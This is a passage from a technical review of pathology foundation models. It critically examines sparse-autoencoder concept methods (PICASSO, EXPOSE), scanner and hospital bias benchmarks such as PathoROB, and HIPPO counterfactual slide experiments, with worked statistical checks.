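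They built a "pan-cancer atlas" by averaging each concept's activation over the most tumour-like tenth of each slide's patches, for 6,812 slides of 14 cancers. They selected these patches with CONCH, by comparing patches with phrases about tumours. The two brain cancers had very similar profiles, as did colon and rectal cancer, while two kidney cancers that arise from different parts of the tubules had distinct profiles. The heatmap shows the five most active concepts specific to each cancer, so every cancer will stand out somewhere. The resemblance between related cancers is evidence that the dictionary's concepts reflect the tissue, because this way of choosing concepts doesn't guarantee it.

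### Drawing a patch from an embedding

The second network, Emb2Img, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. It uses the design of Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images from text, but takes an embedding instead of text. Kim and colleagues trained it on TCGA patches paired with their embeddings.

To show what a feature represents, PICASSO raises its activation on one patch while keeping the other features fixed, decodes the result into an embedding, and uses Emb2Img to generate an image from it. As the activation of a "lymphocyte" feature was raised in steps, the images showed more and more lymphocytes. This addresses a weakness of the usual panels, where the patches differ in many ways and the pathologist has to guess which similarity matters.

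Emb2Img was trained only on embeddings of real tissue. If we lower dark staining and leave tumour density alone, as in the earlier example, hardly any real patch matches the resulting embedding. Emb2Img will still produce an image, perhaps resembling the closest match in its training data, which might be a pale patch with fewer nuclei. A pathologist would then conclude that the staining direction partly represents tumour density. The image shows what Emb2Img learned to associate with an embedding, which can differ from what Virchow2 encodes in it and from how a head uses it.

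Classifier-free guidance may also make a small edit to the embedding look like a large change in the tissue. At each step, Emb2Img predicts the noise once with the embedding and once without it, then multiplies the difference by 6.5 to tie the image more closely to the embedding.

A useful check would be to run Virchow2 on the patch generated from the edited embedding and compare the new embedding with the edited one. If they matched, a plausible piece of tissue could produce the edited embedding. Running the head on the new embedding would then test the whole predictor, not just the head.

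### Integrated Gradients and the top five concepts

The first head that Kim and colleagues examined detects breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, using slides from Camelyon16. They ranked the concepts with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. Let c be the list of concept activations for a patch and G(c) the head's output on the embedding decoded from it. With a baseline of zero, the credit for concept j is

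IGⱼ = cⱼ × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂cⱼ)(αc) dα

Here α scales all the activations together, from 0 (every concept absent) to 1 (the actual patch). At each value of α, we measure how fast the output changes with concept j. We then average these rates and multiply by the concept's activation.

The averaging matters when the output levels off. Suppose a head computes the smaller of 1 and c₁ + c₂, and both activations are 1. At the actual patch, a small change in either activation leaves the output at 1, so the ordinary gradient gives neither concept any credit. On the path from zero, the output rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each concept is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each gets a credit of 0.5. With this method, the credits always add up to G(c) − G(0), which is 1 here.

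But removing either concept alone still leaves the output at 1. Like a Shapley value, this credit can differ from the effect of removing a concept, so Kim and colleagues also measured that effect. They took 1,000 samples that the head had classified as tumour and set the concepts to zero one by one, starting with the one with the highest credit. Removing the top five changed the classification to "normal" in over 80% of the samples.

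This is an intervention on the head, and the effect is large, since the five concepts are only a sixth of the 30 active on a patch. It shows that the head's output depends on those concepts together. How impressive the 80% is depends on what it is compared with.

Kim and colleagues compared it with removing concepts in random order, but they don't specify whether the random concepts came from the 30 active ones or from the whole dictionary of 40,960. If they came from the whole dictionary, only about one patch in 270 would have lost an active concept after five removals, and the baseline would be almost flat for any head. Choosing randomly among the 30 active concepts would be a fairer test. Removing the five with the highest *activation* would be fairer still, because they make up much of the embedding and deleting them is likely to disturb any head.

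Once all 30 concepts are removed, every patch has the same embedding, the SAE's constant offset. If the head classifies that embedding as normal, every order of removal ends with 100% of the calls flipped. The evidence is in how quickly the calls flip, so the gap between the two curves is more informative than the 80% figure.

The samples must be patches, because Camelyon16 has only about 400 slides. Attention pooling has nothing to weigh when there is only one patch, so the experiment tests the evidence in a patch but not the attention weights.

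The baseline of zero is another limitation, because the formula multiplies by cⱼ and so always gives an absent concept an attribution of zero. But absence can be informative. For example, a healthy lymph node is packed with lymphocytes, so a head could learn to classify a patch as tumour partly because they are missing. Integrated Gradients with this baseline would attribute that effect to the concepts that are present.

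### What the two leading concepts contain

Patches that activate the top-ranked concept show cords and sheets of large tumour cells with a few lymphocytes around them. When Kim and colleagues raised its activation, the images generated by Emb2Img showed more tumour cells. Patches for the second concept show lymphocytes mixed with dark-nucleated tumour cells, and raising its activation increased both in the generated images. Removing this feature therefore can't show whether the head responds to the tumour cells or the lymphocytes. It is a composite feature, which an SAE tends to create when two things often occur together.

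They also compared both concepts with spatial transcriptomics, which measured gene activity at 18,582 spots in lymph nodes with metastatic breast cancer. The first concept correlated most with *PIGR* (r = 0.49), a gene that epithelial cells use to transport antibodies. Lymph nodes normally contain no such epithelium, so *PIGR* activity is a reasonable sign of metastasis. The second concept correlated with *MS4A1*, a B-cell marker, which fits the lymphocytes in its patches.

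These correlations support the names more than a pathologist's opinion alone would. But the spots come from only four samples, and *PIGR* is the best match among many genes. The support for the tumour half of the second concept is also weaker than it looks. Its strongest match was *C2orf72* (r = 0.37), which the preprint describes as a candidate marker of metastatic breast cancer. But the paper it cites for this is about a different gene, *C9orf72*, and fat metabolism in the liver.

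Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that the head identifies metastases by established features of the disease. The evidence supports this for the top concept, but it doesn't rule out an additional shortcut, because the experiment covered only tumour calls and the concepts with the most credit. For example, a shortcut that caused false alarms on one scanner might rank low on average and still matter to a hospital with that scanner.

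### A shortcut planted in the training data

To find concepts that respond to folds for the fold experiment, Kim and colleagues labelled 1,000 patches with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones by hand, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart using their concept activations. An L1 penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. They raised and lowered the remaining concepts, looked at the resulting Emb2Img images and kept five concepts that clearly controlled folds.

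To remove a fold, they set these features to zero and decoded the rest. They manually inspected drawings of 100 folded patches and found that switching off just two of the five features removed the fold in more than 80% of them. The 95% interval around 80% is about 71% to 87%. This only shows that Emb2Img no longer draws the fold. Training a new probe to find folds in the edited embeddings would show whether the information was gone.

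Then they trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred mainly with normal tissue, so it could take a shortcut by treating a fold as evidence against a tumour. They tested it on data with the opposite pattern, in which folds accompanied tumours, and repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data.

| Test | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Validation data with the same bias | 0.990 |
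| Test data with the bias reversed | 0.612 |
| Reversed test data, fold features set to zero | 0.950 |

The classifier's sensitivity, the share of tumour samples it labels as tumour, was 99.0% under the old pattern and 61.2% under the new one. Setting the fold features to zero raised sensitivity under the new pattern to 95.0% without retraining.

This design has an advantage over the other experiments because Kim and colleagues created the classifier's dependence on folds themselves, so the edit had a known target. When a study removes a concept from an ordinary head and the output changes, nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell a true finding from a side effect of the edit. Here, the fall to 0.612 is strong evidence that the classifier had learned the dependence, and it came from real folds that passed through Virchow2 before reaching the head. The edit recovered 89% of the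 lost sensitivity, which would be unlikely if the SAE had found unrelated features.

However, the preprint reports sensitivity but not specificity, the share of normal samples that the classifier correctly calls normal. This matters because the absence of a fold was evidence for a tumour in the training data, and setting the fold features to zero makes every patch look unfolded.

To see what could go wrong, let t be 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and let f be 1 if the patch contains a fold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the head computes t − 2f + 0.5 and classifies the patch as tumour if the result is positive.

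| Patch | Where it is common | Score | Score with f set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, no fold | training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Normal, fold | training data | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tumour, fold | reversed test data | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Normal, no fold | reversed test data | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This head classifies every training patch correctly. On the reversed data, it misses every folded tumour and calls every normal patch tumour. Setting f to 0 raises its sensitivity from 0 to 100%, but the head then calls all four kinds of patch tumour, a failure that sensitivity alone would not reveal.

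The real classifier is probably not this bad, since it still detected 61% of the folded tumours before the repair and must have learned something about tumours too. But the edit can't help with normal patches that have no fold, because there is nothing in them to remove. If the shortcut made the classifier label too many of these patches as tumour, it will still do so after the edit. Specificity would show whether this happens, and AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would show whether the classifier still ranks tumour patches above normal ones. If the ranking is good and only the threshold is wrong, a hospital could adjust the threshold.

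Two comparisons would show how much of the recovery comes from removing the fold features. Zeroing five other features with similar activations would show whether any edit of that size raises sensitivity. Decoding the embeddings with no features removed would show whether sensitivity also rises from the SAE's reconstruction alone, which discards almost a fifth of the variance, possibly including some of the fold signal. Kim and colleagues plot sensitivity against the number of fold features removed, but they don't say whether the point with none removed uses the original embeddings or the reconstructed ones.

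Knowing what to look for also helped a great deal. PICASSO started with a thousand labelled examples of artefacts and then searched for the features. A hospital whose classifier uses an unknown shortcut would first have to notice it, perhaps by reading through the classifier's top-ranked concepts. A blind version of the experiment would test whether this is possible. One team would plant a fold, a pen mark or a colour cast, and another would have to identify which, using only the head and the dictionary.

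### Hobnail cells and EGFR mutations

The next head predicts whether a lung adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming lung cells, has a mutation in the gene *EGFR*. Doctors need to know this because certain drugs work well against tumours with the mutation. Pathologists can't reliably see the mutation on an H&E slide, so it is interesting to find out which features the head uses to predict it.

Kim and colleagues again ranked the concepts with Integrated Gradients. They describe the top two as "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow centre of a gland like the heads of nails in a boot sole. Across 530 TCGA patients, their activations correlated with the mutation at r = 0.189 and r = 0.330. Squaring these correlations shows that the concepts individually account for about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status. Those are modest figures for a biomarker, though a head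 that combines many concepts could still predict well.

The evidence is weaker than the small p-values (1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵) suggest, because they are valid only for a correlation chosen in advance. The ranking selected the concepts that mattered most to a head trained to predict the mutation from TCGA slides, and the correlations come from the same collection. Multiplying each p-value by 10,000, as if each concept were the best of the 10,000 common ones, would raise the first to 0.13 and the second to only 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹. That correction is probably too strict, since the ranking doesn't pick concepts by their correlation. Testing the correlations in an independent group of patients would avoid the problem, and Kim and colleagues agree that the finding needs such a test.

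The concept with the stronger correlation fits the name less well. The preprint's figure labels it "Tumor with elongated nuclei", and raising its activation made Emb2Img draw gland linings with longer, darker and more malignant-looking cells. The concept labelled "Hobnailing" has the weaker correlation. Raising its activation added glands with hobnail cells but also the supporting tissue around them, so neither concept isolates the bulging.

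Gene activity doesn't resolve this. In spatial transcriptomics from two patients, the first concept correlated most with *CXCR4* (r = 0.45), a gene active in immune cells, and the related genes suggested T-cell activation. This suggests that the concept includes inflammation near the glands. The concept's correlation with *EGFR* activity was 0.29, but *EGFR* can be active without being mutated. Two patients are also too few to compare mutated and unmutated tumours.

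The abstract incorrectly calls hobnailing a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of *EGFR* mutations. A 2010 literature review, *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?*, had already concluded that the hobnail cell type is a good predictor of these mutations.

The older finding means the concept is not a new discovery, but it also makes the concept more credible, because a method with no access to the literature found something pathologists had already described. SCOPE gained the same kind of support by rediscovering textbook findings.

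The association might still have a simpler cause. In *Correlation analysis between EGFR gene mutation status, ALK positivity and demographic data* (2025), EGFR mutations were more common in tumours that mainly formed glands or grew along the walls of the air sacs, and less common in solid tumours. Hobnail cells bulge into open space, so they need a growth pattern that leaves some. A head could therefore respond to open glands in general and only appear to respond to hobnail cells. Comparing mutated and unmutated tumours within a single growth pattern would test whether hobnailing is still associated with the mutation.

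Testing the head would be even easier. Kim and colleagues could have set the two features to zero and counted how many mutation calls changed, as they did for tumour detection, but they report no such test for this head. They therefore attribute the head's predictions to the two concepts and link the concepts to the mutation, but don't show that the predictions depend on them.

### A simulated lymphocyte therapy

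In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated a cancer treatment in which doctors extract the lymphocytes that have entered a patient's tumour, grow many more of them in the laboratory and return them to the patient. The researchers raised lymphocyte features in the tumour regions of breast cancer slides and then used a survival head to compute a new risk score.

They found the features much as they had found the fold features, with a logistic regression on 100,000 patches. The labels came from another network that detects lymphocytes. The preprint gives the number of features they changed as ten in the main results but five in the methods section. They raised the activations to as much as 10.

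The survival head divides time into four intervals and predicts the risk of death in each, given survival until then. Its concordance index was 0.705, which means that in about 70% of comparable pairs of patients, the head gave the higher risk to the one who died earlier, compared with 50% by chance. Across 76 test patients, Kim and colleagues found that the edited slides had lower risk scores than the originals.

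They report a Mann–Whitney U of 3,827 and a p-value of 4.35 × 10⁻³¹. These numbers don't fit together. The Mann–Whitney test compares every original slide with every edited slide, which makes 76 × 76 = 5,776 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the original has the higher risk. Here that is 66% of the pairs. If the edit had no effect, we would expect half, or 2,888, with a standard deviation of

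√(76 × 76 × 153 / 12) ≈ 271

The observed U is 939 above its expected value, or 3.46 standard deviations, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005. Even if every edited slide had scored below every original, the same calculation would lower the p-value only to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. At least one of the slide count, U and the reported p-value must be wrong.

A p-value of 0.0005 would still count as significant, but the test doesn't suit the design. It assumes two separate groups of patients, whereas here each patient appears in both. If the edit lowered every patient's risk by much less than the differences between patients, U would hardly exceed 2,888. A paired comparison would show how many of the 76 patients' scores fell and by how much, which is also easier to understand.

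Raising lymphocyte features by a large amount lowered the survival head's risk score, so the head is sensitive to those directions. As is common in steering experiments, the preprint doesn't compare the steered value of 10 with the activations found in real lymphocyte-rich tumours, or report what happens when unrelated features, such as those for muscle, go up by the same amount. Setting five or ten features to 10 at once may also produce an embedding that no real tissue would give.

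To find out whether the head uses lymphocytes in its ordinary predictions, one could take slides with many lymphocytes, lower the features to the level of a typical slide, and see whether the risk rises.

None of this would show that the therapy helps patients. The head was trained on people who happened to have more or fewer lymphocytes in their tumours, and they may have differed in other ways. Suppose lymphocytes gather mainly in tumours that respond well to chemotherapy, but have no effect on survival themselves. The head would still associate them with lower risk, so the simulated therapy would appear to work even though a real infusion would do nothing for these patients. The therapy also depends on whether the lymphocytes can recognise the tumour, which an H&E slide doesn't show.

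Kim and colleagues accept that such simulations can't replace clinical trials, but propose using them to choose which treatments and patients to study first. For that purpose, the simulation adds little to the survival head's training data. A researcher could compare the patients in that data directly to see whether lymphocyte-rich patients lived longer, adjusting for stage and treatment.

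## EXPOSE: sparse features and robustness to scanner and hospital

The PICASSO team deliberately linked folds to normal tissue. Similar links arise by accident in ordinary training data because hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently and treat different mixes of patients. If one hospital supplied most of the tumours, a head can do well in training by recognising the hospital. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by finding the SAE features that differ between scanners and deleting them before training the head.

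### The hospital's mark on the embedding

DINOv2 training does little to make an encoder discard traces of the stain or scanner. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took 2,000 TCGA patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A logistic regression on UNI embeddings identified the centre for 95.6% of the patches but the cancer type for only 71.3%. The embeddings clearly contain information about the centre, although the comparison is a little unfair because some patches contain too little to identify the organ, while every patch has passed through a laboratory and a scanner.

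They also defined a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts cover the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch. UNI scored 0.88, UNI2-h and Virchow 0.93, and Virchow2 1.2, the only score above 1. An embedding with no information about either property would score about 1, because 21% of all patch pairs in this dataset share a cancer type and 21% share a centre. The ratio therefore shows which property is stronger, but not how strong either one is.

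The centre also affected predictions. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common class among its nearest neighbours and looked at the mistakes. If the centre didn't matter, one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder. It exceeded 95% for the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2, another public encoder. Logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches, so a trained head doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

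### PathoROB

BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, worked with the company Aignostics and other partners to develop this approach into a public benchmark called PathoROB. It has about 100,000 patches from 34 centres, covering 28 tissue classes. Its four datasets come from Camelyon's lymph nodes, TCGA and a collection of oesophageal cancers, and balance classes across centres. In one of them, each test uses two classes and two centres, which makes it easy to vary how strongly the label correlates with the centre.

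PathoROB's robustness index uses a different scale from the 2025 index, and a score of 1 means full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on it, with a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. BIFOLD also reports that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classification head labeled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue for training.

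Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, computed the index for ten encoders, including these six:

| Encoder | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus | Average | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| H0-mini | 0.717 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.703 | 0.812 | 0.918 | 0.811 | 0.917 |
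| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 | 0.806 |

CONCH is missing because they tested only encoders without text, but BIFOLD lists image-and-text models among the most robust.

The encoders differ most on Camelyon, and its scanners seem to be a large part of the reason. Three of its five Dutch hospitals used the same scanner model, and their patches formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's embedding space. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and each hospital's patches formed a separate cluster.

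Filiot and colleagues also examined a dataset in which the same tissue appears under 7 scanners and 13 stains. In plots of H-Optimus-0 embeddings, changing the scanner mostly shifted the whole cloud of patches without changing its shape. If the shift were the same for every patch, subtracting each scanner's average embedding would remove it. They doubt that correcting the final embedding, as EXPOSE does, can remove all of the scanner's effect, because their fine-tuned encoder became less sensitive to the scanner at many layers, not just the last.

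### Deleting scanner features

Witte and colleagues predict whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. Their images show tissue cores, small discs punched from the removed prostate, all from one hospital in Hamburg. The encoder is H0-mini, a smaller network trained to imitate H-Optimus-0. An SAE with an L1 penalty converts each 768-number embedding into 3,840 features. They tested no other encoder, so the results may not apply to UNI, CONCH or Virchow2.

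EXPOSE uses aligned images of the same 8,141 cores from two scanners, one made by Aperio and one by 3DHistech. This is the best part of the design because both sets of images show the same tissue, so a consistent difference between them must come from the scanning.

EXPOSE averages each feature over a core and trains a linear classifier to tell the two scanners apart. Positive weights point to 3DHistech and negative weights to Aperio. EXPOSE then sets the k features with the highest weights to zero and trains a new linear head to predict relapse, using only Aperio images. PICASSO, by contrast, changed the features without retraining the head.

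Four further sets of images, all from the Aperio scanner, played no part in training. The table gives the AUC for relapse:

| Test set | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 deleted | 3,500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio, as in training | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 3DHistech | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Core from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
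| Thin section (1 µm) | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick section (10 µm) | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average of the last four | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

Witte and colleagues conclude that deleting domain-specific features improves prediction on unseen domains. With 3,500 features deleted, the average over those four sets is 0.008 higher than with the original embedding and 0.013 higher than with the full SAE. However, the details make it doubtful that the gain comes from removing scanner information.

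Changing the scanner didn't lower the original head's score, which was 0.682 on Aperio images and 0.686 on 3DHistech images. EXPOSE deletes the features that distinguish these two scanners, so it had no loss of accuracy to correct.

The largest gain, from 0.655 to 0.677, came on cores from another part of the prostate. The laboratory had cut, stained and scanned these cores in the standard way, so they differ from the training images in tissue rather than preparation.

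Deleting 3,500 features is also a problem because EXPOSE starts with the strongest marker of 3DHistech and works down the ranking, which leaves the 340 features with the lowest weights. These include the strongest markers of Aperio, and unless fewer than 340 weights are negative, all of them are markers of Aperio. Witte and colleagues call the remaining features "domain-independent", but their own ranking ties these features to Aperio, the scanner that produced the training images and all four unseen sets. On 3DHistech images, the deletions lowered the AUC from 0.694 to 0.691.

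Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily as more features are deleted. With 1,024 deletions, the average over the unseen sets was 0.602, lower than with none, although the strongest 3DHistech markers were already gone. Deleting 3,500 features appears to be the best of 13 settings on the same images used for the reported score, but deleting 256 did better on the validation images. The three smaller sets have only about 290 test cores each. If a third of those patients relapsed, an AUC of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.036. The error is smaller when two heads are compared on the same cores, but the paper's error bars reflect only different random seeds, not the choice of patients.

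### What an improvement says about the deleted features

If the gain is real, it would show that the head trained on all the features gave some weight to the deleted ones, because otherwise training without them would have produced essentially the same head. But it wouldn't show that those features were harmful because they carried scanner information.

A simpler explanation is overfitting. The head learns from about 5,700 cores, and with 3,840 inputs it can fit chance patterns in those patients that don't recur in others. It is much less able to do this with 340 inputs. Deleting 3,500 random features and retraining the head would test this explanation. Witte and colleagues deleted random features when measuring robustness but report no such test for accuracy.

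The label "scanner feature" can also be wrong for an individual feature. In the example images, many of the features with the largest scanner weights responded to similar or identical tissue on both machines. For example, a feature for gland linings might have an activation of 3 on Aperio and 3.6 on 3DHistech. The scanner classifier can use that difference, but deleting the feature would also delete its information about glands. Dividing the 3DHistech activation by 1.2 would correct the scanner effect and keep that information.

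Scanner information can also remain in features with small weights. If two features both rise by 1 on 3DHistech, a classifier can put all its weight on one and none on the other, even though both carry the same scanner information. A feature with large activations also needs less weight to have the same effect as one with small activations. Training a new scanner classifier on the remaining features would show how much scanner information is left, but Witte and colleagues don't report doing this.

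Their evidence on the embedding is somewhat better. They use a variant of the robustness index called DoRI, which compares the 20 nearest neighbours with what chance would give. For two outcomes and two scanners it simplifies to

DoRI = 2 × (share with the same outcome − share from the same scanner)

Deleting the features with the highest scanner weights raised DoRI consistently, while deleting random features changed it little until about 1,000 were gone. So the ranking finds features that help group images by scanner.

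DoRI can rise even when the embedding contains no more biology. If 55% of neighbours share the outcome and 90% share the scanner, DoRI is −0.7. If the scanner figure falls to 60% and the outcome figure stays at 55%, DoRI rises to −0.1. The scale also changes with the number of domains. The paper gives −1 as the minimum, but with six sets of images, an embedding grouped entirely by set could score −5.

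### Corrections without an SAE

EXPOSE's only baselines are the original embedding and the full SAE, but researchers have tested several simpler corrections on other data.

Stain normalisation adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference before the encoder processes it. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested it on Camelyon16 while strengthening the link between label and hospital in the training data. When the link was complete, heads on several encoders had an AUC near zero even after Reinhard normalisation, a standard method. An AUC of zero means every normal patch got a higher tumour score than every tumour patch. This can happen if the test data reverse the link, as in PICASSO's fold experiment, and the head has learned only the hospital. Macenko normalisation, another standard method, worked better.

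ComBat corrects the embeddings themselves by estimating how each centre shifts and stretches every dimension, then reversing those changes. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), it lowered a combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, pooling method and dataset. The average change was −0.63 percentage points. ComBat often raised the score on Camelyon16 but almost always lowered it on TCGA's breast cancers.

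Fine-tuning, which changes the encoder itself, has the best results so far. Filiot and colleagues raised the average PathoROB index of their ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 without labels. They report no overall trade-off with performance. For H0-mini, the encoder used in EXPOSE, the index rose from 0.814 to 0.868 and predictions of gene activity improved slightly, but the average score with linear heads on patch-level tasks fell from 83.5 to 82.4. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also found that, on TCGA, slightly fewer of a patch's neighbours shared its tissue class after fine-tuning.

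The easiest remedy may be to train the head on more varied data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that including a few slides with different staining in the training set made heads on UNI2, Virchow and a third encoder noticeably more robust.

It is harder to judge how much tissue information EXPOSE removes, because Witte and colleagues tested only relapse prediction. On Aperio images, 340 features predicted relapse as well as all 3,840. Those 340 may still lack information that another prediction head would need, for example to count lymphocytes. On thin sections, replacing the embedding with SAE features lowered the AUC from 0.605 to 0.578 before any features were deleted. The advantage of an SAE over the other corrections is that a pathologist can inspect the list of deleted features.

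### When one hospital has more of the disease

EXPOSE could use paired scans of the same tissue. But most researchers have slides from different hospitals with different patients, so the disease helps to identify the hospital.

Suppose hospital A treats aggressive cancers, so 80% of its patients relapse, compared with 20% at hospital B. Let r be a feature for aggressive-looking glands that is 1 for every patient who relapses and 0 for everyone else. If the hospitals supply equal numbers of slides, a classifier using only r can identify the hospital with 80% accuracy. EXPOSE would therefore rank r as a hospital feature and might delete it, even though it is the best predictor of relapse. A feature that responds only to hospital A's scanner would also predict relapse with 80% accuracy, so a relapse head might rely on it.

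Subtracting each hospital's average embedding also removes some of the disease signal, because the averages differ in disease as well as scanner. Erasing staining in the earlier example likewise removed information that went along with staining. The average of r is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. After the subtraction, a patient who relapses at A has 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a patient who stays well at B has 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. This might explain some of ComBat's losses, though *Do Center Biases Propagate?* doesn't test it.

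De Jong and colleagues expect this problem to limit any correction made after the encoder has run, because patient groups differ between centres and the directions for centre and biology probably overlap. Balancing the diagnoses across hospitals, as PathoROB does, removes the most obvious link between hospital and biology, but patients may still differ in age or stage. If every tumour slide comes from one hospital and every normal slide from another, no calculation on those slides can separate the effect of the hospital from that of the tumour. Researchers then need new data, such as a few hundred slides scanned at both hospitals.

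### A baseline without the tissue

An easy check is to try to predict the label from the slide's origin alone. Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, a study of brain biopsies that miss the lesion and contain only tissue reacting to it. They trained attention-pooling heads on 245 slides from 186 patients at one hospital in Münster to predict whether the underlying disease was a tumour, an inflammation or neither.

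They had obtained the tissue in two ways. For most tumour patients, they cut the tumour out of the digital slide and kept the margin, which left little tissue. In other cases they had a whole biopsy that pathologists had found non-diagnostic, with a later biopsy supplying the diagnosis. The amount of tissue therefore carried information about the label. They trained a logistic regression on a single number, the logarithm of the patch count, and called it a provenance-only baseline:

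| Task | Chance | Patch count alone | Four encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, inflammation or neither | 0.333 | 0.782 | 0.792–0.798 |
| Brain tumour or metastasis | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.807–0.819 |
| Type of glioma | 0.333 | 0.361 | 0.437–0.581 |
| Origin of metastasis | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.371–0.416 |

The figures are balanced accuracies (the average accuracy over the classes). On the first task, the patch count did almost as well as UNI2-h and Virchow2, so 0.798 is no evidence that the heads recognised a reaction to disease. On the other three tasks, the patch count scored near chance or below, so the heads must have used something other than the patch count.

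The baseline shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the heads used it. Because attention weights add up to one, the patch count could influence the heads only indirectly, for instance because a larger slide is more likely to contain an unusual patch. The heads may instead have recognised other differences between cut margins and whole biopsies, such as staining. Schnorrenberg and colleagues make a similar point and propose testing the heads separately on each kind of slide.

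A baseline can also reveal only shortcuts that involve the variables it includes. The Münster slides came in two file formats, which usually means two makes of scanner. If the mix of gliomas and metastases differed between scanners, a head could separate the two diseases partly by scanner, and the patch count would not reveal this. Adding file format and biopsy year to the baseline would take very little work.

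Two encoders can also be equally accurate but rely on different kinds of patches, as Virchow2 and UNI2-h did on the first task. A neuropathologist reviewed the five patches that contributed most to each prediction. Blood spilled during the biopsy dominated 27.0% of these patches for Virchow2 and 4.0% for UNI2-h. The share was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so the blood doesn't explain the errors.

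Researchers could run the same check on the HPV classifiers trained on TCGA. TCGA's sample names include a code for the hospital, and a model given only this code would show how well the hospital alone predicts HPV.

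## HIPPO and SCALE: counterfactual slides

One way to test whether a head uses an available shortcut is to give it a counterfactual slide, which differs from the original in a chosen way. HIPPO makes these slides by adding or removing patches of real tissue, while SCALE redraws patches to look more like another diagnosis.

### Adding and removing patches

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo, 2024) introduced HIPPO. The method works because an attention-pooling head accepts any number of patches in any order. HIPPO removes a tumour by deleting the embeddings of the patches that contain it and running the head on the rest. It adds a tumour by appending embeddings from another slide.

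Every embedding in the edited set therefore comes from real tissue, not from a grey square or a blurred gland, so the result applies to the encoder and the head together. Only the mixture can be unnatural, for instance when a lymph node consists entirely of tumour.

Some of HIPPO's results are easier to judge with a little algebra. Split a slide into a group of patches T and the rest, R, and let A be the total attention weight of T. If the final layer is linear, the slide's score is

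S = A·S_T + (1 − A)·S_R

where S_T and S_R are the scores that each part would get on its own. Removing T changes the score from S to S_R. Suppose T has a score of 1 and an attention weight of 0.2, and the rest has a score of 2. The slide then scores 1.8, and removing T raises the score to 2, even though T on its own is evidence for a tumour. The effect of removing a group depends on how it compares with the rest of the slide.

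### Removing and transplanting metastases

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues first tested heads that detect breast cancer metastases on Camelyon16, where pathologists have outlined every known tumour. For each of six encoders, they trained five heads and kept the one that did best on the 129 test slides, so the accuracies are slightly inflated. The last three columns give the share of edited slides that the head classified as positive.

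| Encoder | Balanced accuracy, original slides | Tumour patches only | Whole tumour added to normal slides | One tumour patch added to normal slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Virchow2 | 0.959 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

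The UNI head classified every original slide correctly. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed all the tumour patches from the 49 positive slides, it still classified 13 of them as positive, including 9 of the 22 with large metastases. It had classified none of the 80 normal slides as positive, so something in those 13 slides other than the outlined tumour must have caused the positive predictions.

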